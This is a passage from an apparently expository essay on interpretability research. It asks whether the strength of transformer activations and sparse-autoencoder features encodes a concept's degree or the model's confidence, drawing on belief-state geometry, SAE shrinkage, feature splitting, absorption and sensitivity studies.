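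### Beliefs as positions in a triangle

The source is usually a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and repeats this cycle. An observer who joins at an unknown point should give each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first token they see is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer should then give a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0.

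Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one stage, and the centre represents ignorance of the stage. An observer at the centre and an observer at the corner who knows that the next digit is random both expect 0 and 1 with equal probability. They therefore have the same output confidence, even though their concept confidence differs as much as possible.

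Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The correct beliefs for this process form a fractal inside the triangle, which makes an accidental match unlikely. The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict the three correct probabilities from the 64 entries of the final layer's activation vector. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The regression still reproduced it when they fitted it on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

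In this network, strength along a suitable direction equals the degree of belief, apart from a constant, when belief is measured as a probability rather than as log-odds. Raising a belief from 50% to 60% changes the strength as much as raising it from 89% to 99%, although the log-odds rise by 0.4 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. This is consistent with the softmax formula, which concerns the log-odds of tokens, because a vector with 64 entries can represent both these log-odds and the probabilities of beliefs.

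The researcher also has to choose the right direction. Suppose they instead subtract the average activation for "certainly state 2" from the average for "certainly state 1". If the triangle is equilateral, an even split between states 1 and 2, complete ignorance, and certainty about state 3 all give the same reading along this direction. With more than two possible states, it takes more than one number to specify a belief, and a reading along one direction provides only one.

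The researchers used a second process to test whether the network represents beliefs or only its prediction for the next token. This process emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they differ, and many of the 36 possible beliefs about it lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers, so measuring strength at one layer would have missed it.

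Shai and colleagues note that they found a representation of belief but did not test whether the network uses it for updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) offers a partial mechanism by treating attention as moving information within the space of beliefs. Linear readout is not inevitable, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-digit task without it.

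### Many beliefs in one vector

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables, such as its language, topic and tone. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. Correct beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. A network that tracked the processes separately would need 10 dimensions, while one that tracked every combination of states would need 135 to capture 95% of the variation. The trained network needed 11, and the dimensions for different processes were nearly at right angles. The five beliefs would therefore interfere little with each other, but each would still take up two directions instead of one.

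In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai study data from a mixture of different generators. They use linear regression to recover cone-shaped components from a transformer's activations. Each component grows and shrinks with the evidence in the text, so its size seems to represent the degree of belief. The arithmetic of joint probabilities would explain this. Suppose generator A has a probability of 0.8, and its three states have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 given A. The joint probabilities are 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. If new evidence halves the probability of A without favouring any of its states, all three joint probabilities halve, so the component keeps its direction but loses half its length. This matches Olah's "Intensity as Scaling", with probability as the intensity.

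Even then, the length of the whole component, not the reading for one state, measures confidence in the generator. A reading of 0.40 could come from a likely generator whose state is uncertain (0.8 × 0.5) or from an uncertain generator whose state is fairly certain (0.5 × 0.8).

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) brought the method closer to real language. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated SAE directions at each token. Jerpelea arranged the directions in a ring, and at each token the steering had a 5% chance of switching to a neighbouring direction. Each direction had a constant steering strength, so how strongly it was present when active stayed fixed while evidence about which direction was active built up from token to token.

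Jerpelea then trained a second transformer on the text alone. A linear regression on its activations predicted the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.49 and picked the active direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and the steered model picked it 76% of the time. The same regression on a control network, trained on text in which the steering could jump to any of the other seven directions, had an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit didn't depend on learning the ring. Because the regression used the whole activation vector, the result doesn't show whether strength along any one state's direction rose with the evidence.

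The average activations for the eight states were also arranged in a ring, with neighbouring states having more similar averages. This arrangement concerns the states themselves rather than their probabilities. The activation along one state's direction could therefore be high just because a neighbouring state was active, even if the network was certain which state it was.

No one knows the correct beliefs for ordinary text, but researchers can still look for the same geometry. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) grouped SAE features from Gemma-2-9B and fitted a triangle or tetrahedron to each group's activity. In 5 of the 13 most promising groups, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities for some kinds of input better than the best single feature did. None of the three random groups showed this advantage. This is some evidence that a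 single feature's strength misses part of what a group represents. But the test is lenient because it compares three or four coordinates with one feature, and several features together might have predicted just as well.

### Directions that track overall uncertainty

A direction can also measure how uncertain a network should be overall, rather than the probability of any one concept. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) trained small transformers on several tasks with known answers. In one task, a random code gives each of 20 symbols a different partner, and the network receives the pairs one at a time. Before pair number *k*, 21 − *k* partners remain possible. The entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is log₂(21 − *k*) bits, which falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two partners remain. The entropy of the network's predictions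 differed from this by only 0.003 bits on average.

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), a companion paper, reports an absolute correlation above 0.9 between entropy and the main axis of variation in the vectors that attention passes between tokens. Strength along that axis could measure the model's uncertainty, but it could also just count the pairs seen so far. If no symbol repeats, that count would have an absolute correlation with entropy of about 0.96.

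Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, to follow a hidden Markov model with five states. Its final activations formed five clusters, one for each state, and the correct level of certainty varied within each cluster. The positions of the activations therefore reflected both the most probable state and the confidence in it, but the plots don't show that distance from zero measures confidence.

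### Curved beliefs about numbers

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied Meta's language model Llama 3.2. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution without stating its mean or standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution.

The activations for different means lay along a smooth curve, as did those for different standard deviations. The researchers call these curves belief manifolds. Probes distinguished nine means between 300 and 700 with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first of the 16 layers and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less and less useful for pairs further along the range. The mean is therefore easy to read with a set of probes, each suited to its own part of the curve, but hard to read as strength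 along one direction.

The standard deviation is a property of the data, and an observer can know it with near certainty, so it doesn't measure the model's doubt. After seeing 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 200, an observer knows the mean to within about 200/√1000 ≈ 6. The next number is still hard to predict, so output confidence is low even though there is little doubt about the mean or the spread. The curves therefore show how Llama represents the mean and standard deviation, but not how it represents uncertainty about them.

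Uncertainty of that kind may appear when the source changes. The researchers switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers and kept the standard deviation at 100. Llama's predicted mean moved quickly to 700, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. An ideal observer who assumed a single unchanging distribution would adapt much more slowly, and after 300 numbers from the new source would still predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196. But the correct belief depends on what the observer assumes about the source. An observer who allowed for sudden changes would also adapt quickly, so this difference doesn't make Llama's response irrational.

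The curvature also affects steering. Moving activations halfway along the straight line from the average for 300 to the average for 700 produced predictions centred on 500, but their spread was much too wide. Following the curve kept the spread close to 100. At the last layer, the softmax formula implies that a halfway vector averages log-probabilities (apart from the final rescaling). For two perfect bell curves of equal width, this average gives a bell curve of the same width, centred midway between them. The extra spread therefore suggests that Llama's outputs depart from a bell curve, perhaps in the far tails.

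### Networks designed so that strength means probability

Some researchers have tried to build the meaning of strength into the network. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, grouped artificial neurons into vectors called capsules, each responsible for one kind of object, such as the digit 7. A capsule's length was meant to represent the probability that the object is present, and its direction was meant to represent properties such as the digit's thickness or slant. This separates confidence from degree by design. To keep lengths below one, the network "squashes" each raw vector **s** into

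**v** = [‖**s**‖² / (1 + ‖**s**‖²)] × **s** / ‖**s**‖

where ‖**s**‖ is the length of **s**. Raw lengths of 1/3, 1 and 3 become 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the squashed length is a probability, its log-odds are 2 log ‖**s**‖, so they grow with the logarithm of the raw length and not with the raw length itself.

The formula keeps the length between zero and one, but only training can make it a probability. The training penalty applies when the length is below 0.9 for an object that is present and, at half weight, when it's above 0.1 for an object that is absent. In both cases the penalty is the square of the gap. If an image leaves a probability *p* that the object is present, the length with the smallest average penalty is

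(0.1 + 1.7*p*) / (1 + *p*)

This gives a length of 0.63 for a probability of 50% and 0.86 for a probability of 90%. Even a perfectly trained capsule's length would therefore rise with the probability but not equal it. A researcher would need to know the training penalty to convert one into the other. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) later dropped the scheme and criticised the squashing function as unprincipled. It gave each capsule one number for the probability that the object is present and a separate matrix for the object's position and orientation.

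Concept bottleneck models represent each concept with a single number instead of a vector. A bird classifier of this kind first scores human-labelled concepts, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak", and then identifies the bird from those scores alone. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found that the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which is known as leakage.

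A network trained to output a concept's probability can still use the exact value for something else. For example, it could give "red wings" a score of 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another, although the wings are plainly red in both. Later layers could use the gap to tell the species apart, while a person reading the scores would see a small difference in confidence. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the natural remedies did not fully remove this leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used yes-or-no concept values and added a separate channel for information that the listed concepts miss. The yes-or-no values limit leakage, but they discard the graded score and any confidence it expressed.

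### Varying a quantity in the prompt

An experimenter usually can't calculate the right belief for a large language model, but can control a quantity in the prompt, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in their Tylenol test. They measured the emotion directions at the colon just before Claude's reply, about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated this part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B and also found that numerical quantities changed the readings, so the effect isn't limited to Claude.

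Salience is especially hard to rule out for measurements at that colon, because the model is about to reply to someone who may have taken an overdose, and fear is relevant to nearly everything it might write.

### A crossed design

The test with several witnesses to a soup's temperature varies only the evidence. A crossed design also varies the degree, with the evidence held fixed. Suppose a prompt explains that a cook either heated a soup to a stated temperature above the room's or left it at room temperature, with equal chances. A sensor then reports that the cook heated it. If that sensor is right 80% of the time, the probability of heating is 80%. If it is right only 20% of the time, the probability is 20%. Crossing two temperatures with two sensors gives four prompts, for which the possible readings of strength make different predictions, up to a scale and an offset:

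| Temperature if heated | Probability of heating | Strength as degree | Strength as log-odds | Strength as expected temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C above room | 20% | 10 | −1.4 | 2 |
| 10 °C above room | 80% | 10 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 40 °C above room | 20% | 40 | −1.4 | 8 |
| 40 °C above room | 80% | 40 | 1.4 | 32 |

All four prompts can end with the same sentence, such as "The blue sensor reports that the cook heated the soup", with the temperature and the sensor's reliability given earlier. Measuring the feature's strength at the end of that sentence keeps the wording and the number of mentions of heat constant. Salience is harder to control because a hotter soup may matter more to the story, but the experimenter can add versions in which the next question is about the soup's temperature and others in which it is about the cook's name.

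The experiment needs more than two levels of each variable. If strength grew with the logarithm of the expected temperature, the effects of temperature and probability would add up, just as they would if the direction mixed degree with confidence. More extreme probabilities would distinguish these cases, because going from 80% to 99% raises the logarithm of the expected temperature by only 0.2 but raises the log-odds by 3.2. The experimenter should also ask the model how probable it is that the cook heated the soup, since strength could track the model's belief accurately even when that belief is wrong.

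As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full crossed design on activation strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a concept's probability from how strongly its vector is present, but it assumes that a logistic classifier on the activations gives the model's belief, which is the claim in question.

Some other studies partly separate evidence from content. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) used the activations of 22 models to predict how strong the evidence for a medical claim is, on a four-level scale. The models' stated grades were almost unrelated to the true ones. But each claim came with its own grade, so the content varied along with the evidence. *U-Space* (2026) finds separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting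 evidence and general uncertainty. If models store doubt in such directions, strength along the heat direction could represent only the degree of heating, while other directions in the same vector represent doubt about it. A crossed experiment should measure those directions too.

The closest match is *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which varied a coin's proportion of heads and the number of tosses separately. The proportion is a matter of degree, and the number of tosses determines how certain one can be about it. The paper measured this certainty by adding tosses and checking how far the model's prediction moved. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees 6 heads in 8 tosses gives the next toss a 70% chance of heads. If 16 more tosses produce only 4 heads, that estimate falls to 42%. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, the same new evidence lowers the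 estimate only from 74% to 65%.

Li and colleagues used these movements to calculate how many new tosses the old belief was worth. For an ideal observer, this equals the number of old tosses. Across nine models, 64 old tosses were worth 20 to 53 new ones when the prompt listed them and 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. When three of the models first reasoned in writing, which included writing down the counts, the 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 whether the prompt listed them or gave only the totals.

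Li and colleagues also looked for this certainty in the activations. They added the difference between the mean activations for 64 tosses and 8 tosses to the activations for a short record. The short record was then worth 3 to 5 tosses in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 17 for the long one, and 2 to 3 tosses in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 21. Adding a direction for the proportion of heads did change the models' predictions. In these two models, then, the proportion behaves like a direction, but a difference of means found no such direction for certainty about it. Li and colleagues suggest that the models estimate the amount of evidence from the text each time instead of keeping a running count.

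They judged the models by their predictions and did not report how strength along the proportion direction changes with the number of tosses. A direct test would compare records of different lengths with the same proportion of heads. For example, 6 heads in 8 tosses and 48 in 64 are the same proportion, but the log-odds that the coin favours heads rise from about 2.3 to about 10. Strength along the direction should be nearly equal for the two records if it tracks the proportion, and much larger for the longer record if it tracks confidence in a bias towards heads.

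## Sparse autoencoder features at weak and strong activation

Researchers rarely know how certain a model should be about ordinary text, but they can check whether some concepts are present in it. For those concepts, they can count how often the concept is present when a feature activates at each strength. Arabic script suits this well because its characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character.

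### An Arabic-script feature

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer transformer and examined some features across their full range of activation. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data. Arabic script accounted for 25% of the tokens that barely activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it above 5. The table converts these shares into odds, p/(1 − p), and compares them with the odds for a random token.

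| Tokens | Share in Arabic | Odds of Arabic | Rise in odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.13% | 1 to 768 | | |
| Feature barely active | 25% | 1 to 3 | 256-fold | 5.5 |
| Feature active at any strength | 81% | 4.3 to 1 | about 3,300-fold | 8.1 |
| Strength above 5 | 98% | 49 to 1 | about 37,600-fold | 10.5 |

Even the weakest activations are strong evidence that a token is Arabic, although three out of four of them occur on non-Arabic tokens. About half of the total rise in log-odds comes from the feature being active at all, and the rest comes from the activation being strong rather than weak.

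The percentages depend on how common Arabic is. If Arabic were ten times rarer and activations still raised the odds by the same factors, a faint activation would indicate a 3% chance of Arabic and a strong one an 83% chance. If half the collection were Arabic, a faint activation would indicate a chance of more than 99%.

These are the probabilities an observer would assign after seeing only the activation. They need not match the model's own belief, and for Arabic script they probably don't. A word's characters show which script it is in, so a model has little reason to be 25% sure. Even if a model were certain about every token, a feature could still activate weakly on three non-Arabic tokens for each Arabic one.

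Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random starting point. Its autoencoder had a very similar Arabic feature (correlation 0.91), but this one was more specific to Arabic at activation strengths between 0 and 1. If the faint activations reflected reasonable uncertainty about particular tokens, they should be roughly the same in both networks. The difference suggests that at least some of them were noise from one network or its autoencoder.

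### Correlations with likelihood ratios

Bricken and colleagues compared the activation strength of four features with a score calculated from the text alone. For Arabic, the score was log [P(text | Arabic) / P(text)], which measures how much more probable a piece of text is in Arabic than in the data as a whole. When a concept is rare, this score is almost the same as the log-likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, so a feature whose strength measured log-odds should follow it closely.

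| Feature | Correlation with score | Where feature and score disagree |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.8 | The score misses sequences that contain spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-" ("the") |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the token that begins most Hebrew characters |
| Base64, a way of writing computer data as text | 0.38 | The score also picks out hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

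The low correlations are thus mostly due to poor scores or to several features jointly representing one concept, so they are weak evidence against the view that activation strength shows confidence. The high correlations don't support that view much either. The researchers reduced the DNA score to a yes or no before calculating the correlation, so we can't tell from it whether strength follows finer differences in evidence. For Arabic, more than 99.8% of tokens are in other scripts, so a feature that was simply on or off could also have a high correlation.

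In one way, the DNA feature behaved as a measure of confidence might. It was sometimes inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence, and by the end of a long sequence it was the only active feature. This would fit growing confidence, because "CAT" could be an ordinary word, and each further group of letters makes DNA more probable. But the pattern may arise because other features specialise in the beginnings of sequences. The DNA feature was also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before any DNA letters had appeared, so its strength there seems to reflect what the model expects next rather than what it has read.

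### Weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues tested a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. References to the bridge can't be identified by a range of characters, so they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score about 1,000 of the feature's activations by how well the text matched the feature's description. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. The weaker ones also included references to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments.

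These scores measure how closely a text is related to the bridge, not the probability that it is about the bridge. The lower scores at weak activation therefore show that the feature is less specific there, but not why. Templeton and colleagues offered confidence as one of five possible reasons.

The explanation for weak activation with the most direct support is that features respond weakly to related ideas. For instance, a feature for transit infrastructure responded strongly to trains, tunnels and ferries, and weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. Both involve routes through something, but it is hard to see what the model would be uncertain about.

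The directions of the features are consistent with this. The features closest in direction to the bridge feature included those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away. A text about Alcatraz would therefore tend to produce an activation vector that points partly along the bridge feature's direction. For related concepts like these, "a weak response to a related idea" and "interference" may describe the same overlap.

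Overlap in meaning can't explain every weak activation, though. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a general feature that was weakly active on texts unrelated to its supposed concept. Interference from unrelated features or poor separation by the autoencoder would explain this better.

A mistaken description can also make a feature's activity look inconsistent. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that was active on some base64 strings, with no obvious rule at first, and then discovered that it responded to strings that decode into readable text. Anyone who had described it as a general base64 feature would have seen seemingly arbitrary gaps in its activity.

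Small errors in a feature's direction are another possibility, and Bricken and colleagues suggested that they would show up mainly at low strengths. Suppose a feature's direction is 10 degrees away from its concept's true direction. When that concept has a value of 6, the feature reads 6 × cos 10° ≈ 5.9, which is almost correct. But an unrelated concept with a value of 6 that lies in the direction of the error gives a reading of 6 × sin 10° ≈ 1.0. Many weak readings would then come from the wrong concept, while strong ones would nearly always come from the right one, even if the model were not uncertain.

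The decline in specificity also appears in features other than those Templeton and colleagues chose for their simple interpretations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and found that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations did not yet fit a single concept well. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe many features as interpretable only when they activate strongly.

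Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about the weakest activations, because they found that rounding small values to zero could improve specificity without increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error much. The small increase in error is weak evidence that these values carry no information, because the error depends on squares. Removing a strength of 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the squared error, while removing a strength of 4 adds 16.

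### How training changes the strengths

If two autoencoders give different activation strengths for the same language model and text, the difference can't come from the model's beliefs. Comparing autoencoders is therefore a good way to find out how much the strength depends on the autoencoder.

The autoencoders used by Bricken and Templeton's teams had an L1 penalty, which charges a price for the sum of all activations in order to keep most of them at zero. Suppose a concept has a true value of *g* along a direction of length one, and the autoencoder reports an activation of *a*. Ignoring all other features, training minimises

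(*g* − *a*)² + λ*a*

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is at *a* = *g* − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a true value of 4 is reported as 3.5, a value of 1 as 0.5, and a value of 0.4 as 0. This effect is called shrinkage. It also changes ratios, since the first value was four times the second but is now seven times as large. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) gives the same result, derived by Wright and Sharkey, as *g* − *cd*/2, where *c* is the penalty and *d* the number of dimensions. The extra *d* appears if the squared error is averaged over the dimensions instead of summed.

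Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in autoencoders trained on real language models. They kept each autoencoder's choice of active features but adjusted the features' strengths to minimise the reconstruction error. The strengths tended to rise in autoencoders with an L1 penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a toy network, where the adjustment raised the strengths by 22.5% on average.

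Newer designs mostly avoid shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) separates deciding which features are active from estimating how active they are, and applies the penalty to the first step. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. A top-k autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues proposed for language models, keeps the *k* largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. In Bal's test, adjusting a top-k autoencoder's strengths changed them by only −0.05% on average.

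Without shrinkage, the design of a sparse autoencoder still affects weak activations. The table shows the activations that three designs would produce for a heat feature, assuming a shrinkage of 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 and a top-k limit of two features.

| True value for heat | Values of two other features | With L1 penalty | With JumpReLU | With top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
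| 0.6 | 3 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 3 and 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |

The heat is the same in the second and third rows, but the top-k autoencoder gives the heat feature an activation above zero only when fewer other features are strong. An activation of zero can therefore occur because a text has little to do with heat or because it has a lot to do with other things. Gao and colleagues thought that using exactly *k* features for every token was probably suboptimal.

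An alternative is to adapt the cutoff to each input, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues do in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*. They calculate a score for each feature, subtract a threshold, and set negative results to zero. They choose the threshold so that the remaining values add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 1.6 and 0.3 need a threshold of 1.3 and become 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the second score were 0.3, the threshold would be 1, and the first feature's strength would rise from 0.7 to 1.

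These strengths are shares of a reconstruction, not probabilities, although they lie between zero and one and add up to one. If an image plainly shows both a dog and a ball, the two can't each have a strength of 1, however certain the network is about both. A strength of 0.7 could therefore mean that something else is also in the picture.

Gao and colleagues also found that an autoencoder's design affects how well simple explanations fit its features. They used an automated method that describes a feature by short patterns of tokens, and compared autoencoders of the same size and similar sparsity on GPT-2 small. The explanations covered at least 1.5 times as large a share of a feature's activations with the top-k design as with the L1 penalty, while keeping more than 90% of their precision. They took this as evidence that top-k features have fewer spurious activations. The language model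 was the same in both cases, so the extra weak activations with the L1 penalty can't have reflected the model's uncertainty.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that a few very large values in the activation vectors can also distort the features. It compares standard autoencoders with ones in which the main axis of variation bypasses the autoencoder. One language model wrote explanations of the 100 most important features, and another used them to predict when the features would be active on new text. For Pythia-1.4B, the bypass raised the prediction score from 0.551 to 0.732, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the two language models swapped roles, the score rose from 0.669 to 0.743. Yet classifiers that used the 20 most informative features were about as accurate with either kind of autoencoder. The bypass seems to have made individual features easier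 to explain without adding much information overall.

### Splitting and absorption

The size of an autoencoder's dictionary also affects what a feature's activation strength means, because one feature in a small dictionary can become several more specific features in a larger one. This is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in an autoencoder with about a million features, two in one with four million, and eleven in one with 34 million. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096, and many more in a dictionary of 16,384.

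In the dictionary of 4,096 features, one base64 feature favoured letters and another favoured digits. This difference helps predict the next token. The tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit is a sign that the next token is not a digit. A researcher who used only the letter feature to detect base64 would see its activation drop to zero at every digit, even though the whole string was base64.

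Absorption occurs when a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one activates in its place. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India and Asia. Every text about India is also about Asia, but an autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning one for India and another for "Asia except India".

Training favours combining concepts into one feature, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network represents Asia and India along two perpendicular directions of length one, **a** and **i**, and a text has a value of 1 along each. Its activation vector is **a** + **i**. To produce this vector, two separate features need activations of 1 each, a total of 2, while a single feature halfway between them, also of length one, needs an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.4. An L1 penalty favours the combined feature because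 its total activation is lower, and a top-k limit favours it because only one feature is active instead of two.

Suppose that the dictionary contains the Asia direction and this combined feature, and that the text's value for Asia stays at 2 while its value for India rises.

| True value for Asia | True value for India | Asia feature | Combined India feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
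| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |

Each row reconstructs the activation vector perfectly, but the Asia feature falls to zero as it becomes clearer that the text is about India, even though the true value for Asia stays the same. Someone who read that feature's strength as confidence would conclude that the model was becoming less sure that the text was about Asia.

To check that the information is still there when a feature is inactive, researchers train a probe to recognise, say, tokens that start with S, and identify the autoencoder feature that normally does the same. They then look for tokens where the feature is inactive but the probe is right. If another active feature points in much the same direction as the probe and accounts for the probe's score, they count the case as absorption. Because the probe uses the same activation vector as the autoencoder, the network must have represented the letter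 even though the feature for it was inactive.

### How often features stay silent

In its 2024 study of sensitivity, Anthropic's interpretability team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to the concepts of several well-known features. Even in passages rated 9 or 10, the features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were usually inactive on every token. For example, the tourist-attraction feature was inactive throughout a passage about visiting Angkor Wat. But a different feature, for the history of tourist attractions, was active in every passage on the topic rated at least 9. Several features may therefore represent a broad concept together. If so, the strength of any one of them would be a poor measure of the model's confidence in that concept.

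A feature can also fail to activate on texts that closely resemble the ones that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* without using descriptions of the features. For each of 2,061 features of Google's Gemma 2 2B, they showed a language model 15 texts that activated the feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 with very good interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth.

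To check whether the new texts were simply bad imitations, the researchers had people judge them without knowing where they came from. The judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of further real examples. Most of the failures were therefore due to the feature rather than to bad imitation.

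Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Feature splitting and feature absorption would both produce such a decline. The true figures may be lower, because the researchers left out rare features and features that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the largest autoencoders. The researchers also counted only whether a feature was active, and left activation strength to future work.

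Anthropic's study got much poorer results partly because it tested features against the broad concepts in their labels, while Tian and colleagues tested them against texts like those that already activated them. A feature can reliably detect a narrow pattern and still miss most examples of the concept it is named after.

Bal's toy network shows that a feature can be silent without any absorption. The network represented 32 features in eight dimensions, with some pairs in opposite directions. An autoencoder feature for one member of a pair can't be negative, so it was always zero when only the other member was present. In the better of two autoencoders, this happened for two of the 22 features that the network represented well. A standard comparison of directions ignores signs, so it rated both matches as almost perfect. A researcher who relied on it would believe they had a working detector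 when it never responded. In GPT-2 small, Bal found one silent match among seven, which is too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Comparing whole distributions

Averages and on-or-off counts discard most of the information in activation strengths. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares the full distributions of a feature's strengths across concepts, such as news topics, and scores how far apart they are from 0 to 1. For news topics in Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.37 for single entries of the activation vector and 0.71 for the features of an autoencoder with 65,000 features. For emotions, the improvement was smaller, from 0.32 to 0.45. Part of the improvement may come from sparsity itself, because a feature that is active for only one concept automatically scores 1.

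High activation alone often did not identify a concept. The researchers listed the 80 features with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In an autoencoder with 16,000 features, about 18% of the listed features appeared on all four lists, compared with 38% for the entries of the activation vector. Such a feature can be strongly active on both nouns and verbs, so high activation does not show which of the two the model has identified.

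Fereidouni and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to convert a strength into a probability for each concept. They divided the height of that concept's curve at the observed strength by the sum of all the curves' heights at that strength. Suppose that at a strength of 3, the curves have heights of 0.30 for sport, 0.10 for business, and 0.05 each for science and world news. The probability of sport is then 0.30 / 0.50 = 60%.

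Like the two-curve formula, this conversion gives an observer's probability, which may differ from the network's, and it assumes that all four topics are equally common. The researchers used it only for strengths within 2.5 standard deviations of a concept's average, because they had too little data to trust the curves beyond that range. It therefore doesn't cover the most extreme activations, which would be the first to trigger an alarm in a monitoring system.

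The distributions have been described as roughly Gaussian, but the log-odds then rise linearly with activation strength only if the curves have equal widths. SAE features are also zero for most tokens and never negative, so a Gaussian can at best describe a feature's nonzero activations.

### Whether the strengths could be probabilities

Probabilities must be consistent with each other. For example, if every image in a set that shows a tennis racket also shows tennis, the probability of tennis can't be lower than the probability of a tennis racket. If activation strengths measured confidence, they should be consistent in the same way, at least after conversion to a common scale. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct probabilities.

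Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, ran checks of this kind on six types of autoencoder, trained on three image encoders. They treated a larger activation as stronger evidence for a concept, so they expected the general feature to be active whenever the specific one is, to be at least as strong on average, and to tend to rise with it.

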